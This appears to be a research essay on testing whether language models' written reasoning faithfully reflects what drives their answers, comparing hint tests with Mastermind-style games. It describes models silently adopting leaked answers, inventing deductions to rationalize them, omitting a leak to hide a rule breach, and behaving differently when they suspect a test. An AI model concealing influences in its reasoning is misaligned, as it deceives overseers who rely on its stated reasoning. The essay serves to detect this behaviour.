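*Unspoken Hints* supports METR's main result with evidence from GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash. Those models often acknowledged hints in the form of equations, but when a hint simply stated the answer, they adopted it without saying so. Written reasoning therefore seems to be most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer, which is another reason to use difficult game positions. An experimenter could find such positions in Mastermind with METR's method by showing a model each position with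 many different sets of symbols, asking for an immediate guess each time, and keeping the positions where those guesses rarely fit the clues.

Even in a difficult game, the reasoning may not reveal every influence on the move. METR warns that a model reviewing a résumé may consider a protected characteristic without any trace of this in the text, because this kind of bias requires no planning. Similarly, a model can copy a leaked Mastermind code in one step, even on a board it could never solve without writing out its reasoning.

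### What each kind of test can see

A hint test identifies one cause of an answer and reveals little else, so a model could pass by mentioning the hint even if the rest of its reasoning were false. In a game, an experimenter can check every claim about the hidden state but cannot tell what caused a move without an intervention, such as editing the reasoning. For example, the studies of Clue by Ansell and Toney-Wails count each player's incorrect deductions but cannot show which of them led to an accusation.

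| | Hint test | Reversed questions | Guessing game with computed clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known for certain | What the hint said; over many trials, how often it changed answers | That two answers contradict each other | The hidden state and everything the clues prove |
| Failures it can detect | Leaving out a known influence | Changing facts or arguments to suit a favoured answer | False or unproved deductions, overconfidence, moves that contradict the reasoning |
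| Share of the reasoning checked | Only whether it mentions and relies on the hint | The differences between two arguments | Every claim about the game, but not the model's habits or preferences |
| Realism | Ordinary questions, artificial hints | Naturally worded questions | An artificial task, but one with many connected steps |
| Risk of memorized answers | High, as many questions are public | High, but recall should not depend on word order | Low with random codes and unfamiliar symbols |
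| Signs that it is a test | A leaked answer looks suspicious | Few, as each question looks normal | The game is obvious, but the check on the reasoning is not |
| Main cost | Many runs in which the hint has no effect | Many answers to each question | Several turns per game, and extracting the claims |

Neither game-based tests nor tests on open-ended tasks can detect every kind of unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues point out that if a model uses a hidden shortcut but writes coherent reasoning, only tests with access to the model's internals will reveal the shortcut.

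Memorization is less of a problem for hint tests than it might seem from the table. These tests compare the model's answers to the same question with and without the hint, so having memorized the answer mostly makes the model less likely to follow the hint. But a model that remembers the answer has little need to reason, which makes its stated reasoning less informative.

In both games and open-ended tasks, a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. If it recognizes a planted answer as a test, for example, it may ignore the answer or take care to mention it. Mastermind doesn't need a far-fetched story like the one in Smith and colleagues' test of Gemini, but a model that knows it is playing a game may still reason more carefully than it would for an ordinary user.

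Neither kind of test costs much. Young paid $48.99 to have Sonnet judge all 10,276 cases. Runs that yield nothing are a larger expense, because hints in the prompt changed the answer only about a third of the time. The reversed questions required nearly 97,000 answers from each model. In a game, most of the effort of checking goes into extracting the claims.

### Planting a leaked clue in Mastermind

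An experimenter can combine the two approaches by planting a hint in a game. Suppose the six colours in Mastermind are numbered 1 to 6, and the opening guess 1122 scores nothing. The code then contains only the digits 3 to 6, so 4⁴ = 256 codes remain. The experimenter makes copies of the game and, in some of them, adds a line that looks like stray output from the game's software and gives the code as 3546. In other copies the line gives different codes, and in a control group a similar line contains no code.

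If the model guesses 3546 much more often when the line contains it, the leak influenced the guess. There are 256 possible codes, so a single match is also much less likely to be luck than in a four-option exam, unless the model often guesses 3546 even without the leak, which the control group tests.

The design also removes the difficulty with correct hints. In an exam, a correct hint and good reasoning lead to the same answer, so a model that does not mention the hint may have worked out the answer itself. In the game, the clue supports 256 codes equally, so no valid deduction can single out 3546. The model also cannot tell a true leak from a false one before it guesses.

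The experimenter can now score the reasoning in two ways. The table shows four things a model might write before guessing 3546, assuming the comparison between copies has shown that the leak influenced its guesses.

| What the model writes | Are the deductions valid? | Does it disclose the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| "A log line gives 3546, which fits the clue." | Yes | Yes |
| "The code uses only 3 to 6, so I will try 3546." | Yes | No |
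| "The clue proves that the code starts with 3, so I will try 3546." | No | No |
| "A log line gives 3546, and the clue proves it is right." | No | Yes |

An ordinary game test would pass the second text, and an ordinary hint test would pass the fourth. The third text is the clearest case of rationalization. A solver can identify its invented step, whereas a hint test on an exam question would need an expert in the subject to do so.

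Some variations would make the experiment more informative. The leaked code could contain a 1, which the clue rules out, so that a model playing the code has to ignore the clue, misreport it, or say that it trusts the leak more. The leak could give the code as a calculation, in which case METR's results suggest that the model's stated reasoning will usually show the working. The rules should also specify whether the player may use information from outside the game. If they forbid it, a model may omit the leak to hide a breach, a motive it wouldn't have if they allowed it.

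The experimenter can also alter a clue, which is less likely to look like a test. In the two-digit game, the response to 12 was one misplaced digit, which left 23, 24, 31 and 41. Changing the response to one exact match leaves 11, 13, 14, 22, 32 and 42 instead. The two sets share no codes, so if the guess moves from one set to the other, the response must have affected it. The experimenter can then check whether the reasoning uses the response and draws the right conclusions from it.

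The closest published experiment seems to be one by Cornish and Rogers, which Young describes. They gave R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Giving hints in a Mastermind position where many codes are still possible could show how much of that difference arises because helpful hints agree with the model's own deductions.

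### Whether results transfer

No published study appears to have measured the faithfulness of the same models' reasoning in both guessing games and hint tests. Researchers have tested R1 in both, but they measured different things, often with different versions of the model. It is therefore unknown whether a model whose reasoning is faithful in Mastermind will be more likely to mention what influences its other answers.

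The exam tests themselves give little reason to expect close agreement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost no unfaithful pairs among the reversed questions, but in Anthropic's test it failed to mention three-quarters of the hints that influenced it. The first rate covers all pairs and the second only answers that a hint had changed, but the two studies still suggest opposite conclusions about whether the model's reasoning is trustworthy. Zaman and Srivastava found that even the ranking of models can depend on the measure. Removing the reasoning changed Gemma's answers more often than those of the two Llama models, but training the models to forget individual steps changed Gemma's answers less often.

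Some broad patterns may transfer between games and open-ended tasks even if the scores do not. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models trained to reason were usually more faithful than comparable models without that training, and *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention cues much more often than non-reasoning models. GPT-4.1's dependence on written reasoning in TurnBench also parallels the effect of difficulty on open-ended tasks.

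A proper study of transfer between games and exams would test the same model versions on both, with the same kinds of hint and the same judge. It would use METR's method to match the tasks for how much each model needs to write, and it would need access to the raw reasoning. Otherwise, a difference in results might only reflect difficulty or the use of a summarizer. The analysis should also account for general ability, since stronger models might do better on both tasks for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

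The study would need many models. With 12, as in Young's experiment, the correlation between the two scores must exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and with 30 it must exceed about 0.36. Models from the same developer are not independent, so even 30 might be too few. A measure that does not depend on the task would help. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* notes that hint tests and edits must be redesigned for each setting. It proposes comparing how strongly the answer depends on the words of the prompt and on those of the reasoning. This method requires the model's weights, but researchers could apply it in the same way to a Mastermind guess and an exam answer.

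### Tasks with no answer key

Unlike exam questions, many requests to language models have no correct answer, such as requests for advice about a job offer, comments on an essay, or a plan for a research project. Arcuschin and colleagues expect unfaithful reasoning to be harder to detect in such tasks, because several arguments may be reasonable and a model can give whichever one supports the conclusion it already tends towards. They think longer, conversational tasks will probably need new measures and human judges.

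The main game checks do not work on open-ended tasks, since there is no consistent set to compare with the reasoning. A hint test adapts more easily because it needs only a known influence, not a correct answer. An experimenter could repeatedly ask a model to mark a research plan out of ten, and say in half the prompts that the user wrote it. If the average mark is higher for those prompts but only the plan's quality appears in the reasoning, the reasoning omits something that affected the mark. *Position* describes sycophancy as a failure to give the same response when only the user's preferences have changed. Checking for it often requires no outside source of truth.

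On open-ended tasks, it is hard to tell whether a change to the prompt has affected the response. Two essays generated from the same prompt will differ anyway, so the experimenter needs a defined outcome, such as a mark or a recommendation, and many samples from each version of the prompt. Changes in tone or emphasis are harder to measure, and a language model used as a judge may share the bias under investigation.

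Evaluators can still check parts of a free-form answer as they would in a game. For example, a research plan's budget may not add up, or the plan may recommend one method after arguing that another is better in every respect. These checks cover only a small part of the text, and a plan can pass them all even if its reasoning omits the main influence on the recommendation.

Stated reasoning can also be incomplete on a long task. A model probably needs to write in order to plan a year of experiments, so METR's findings suggest that much of the planning will be visible. But a preference for the user's favourite hypothesis could determine, in a single step, which of two plans the model chooses. If the model left that preference out of its reasoning, the omission would be harder to notice among pages of real planning.
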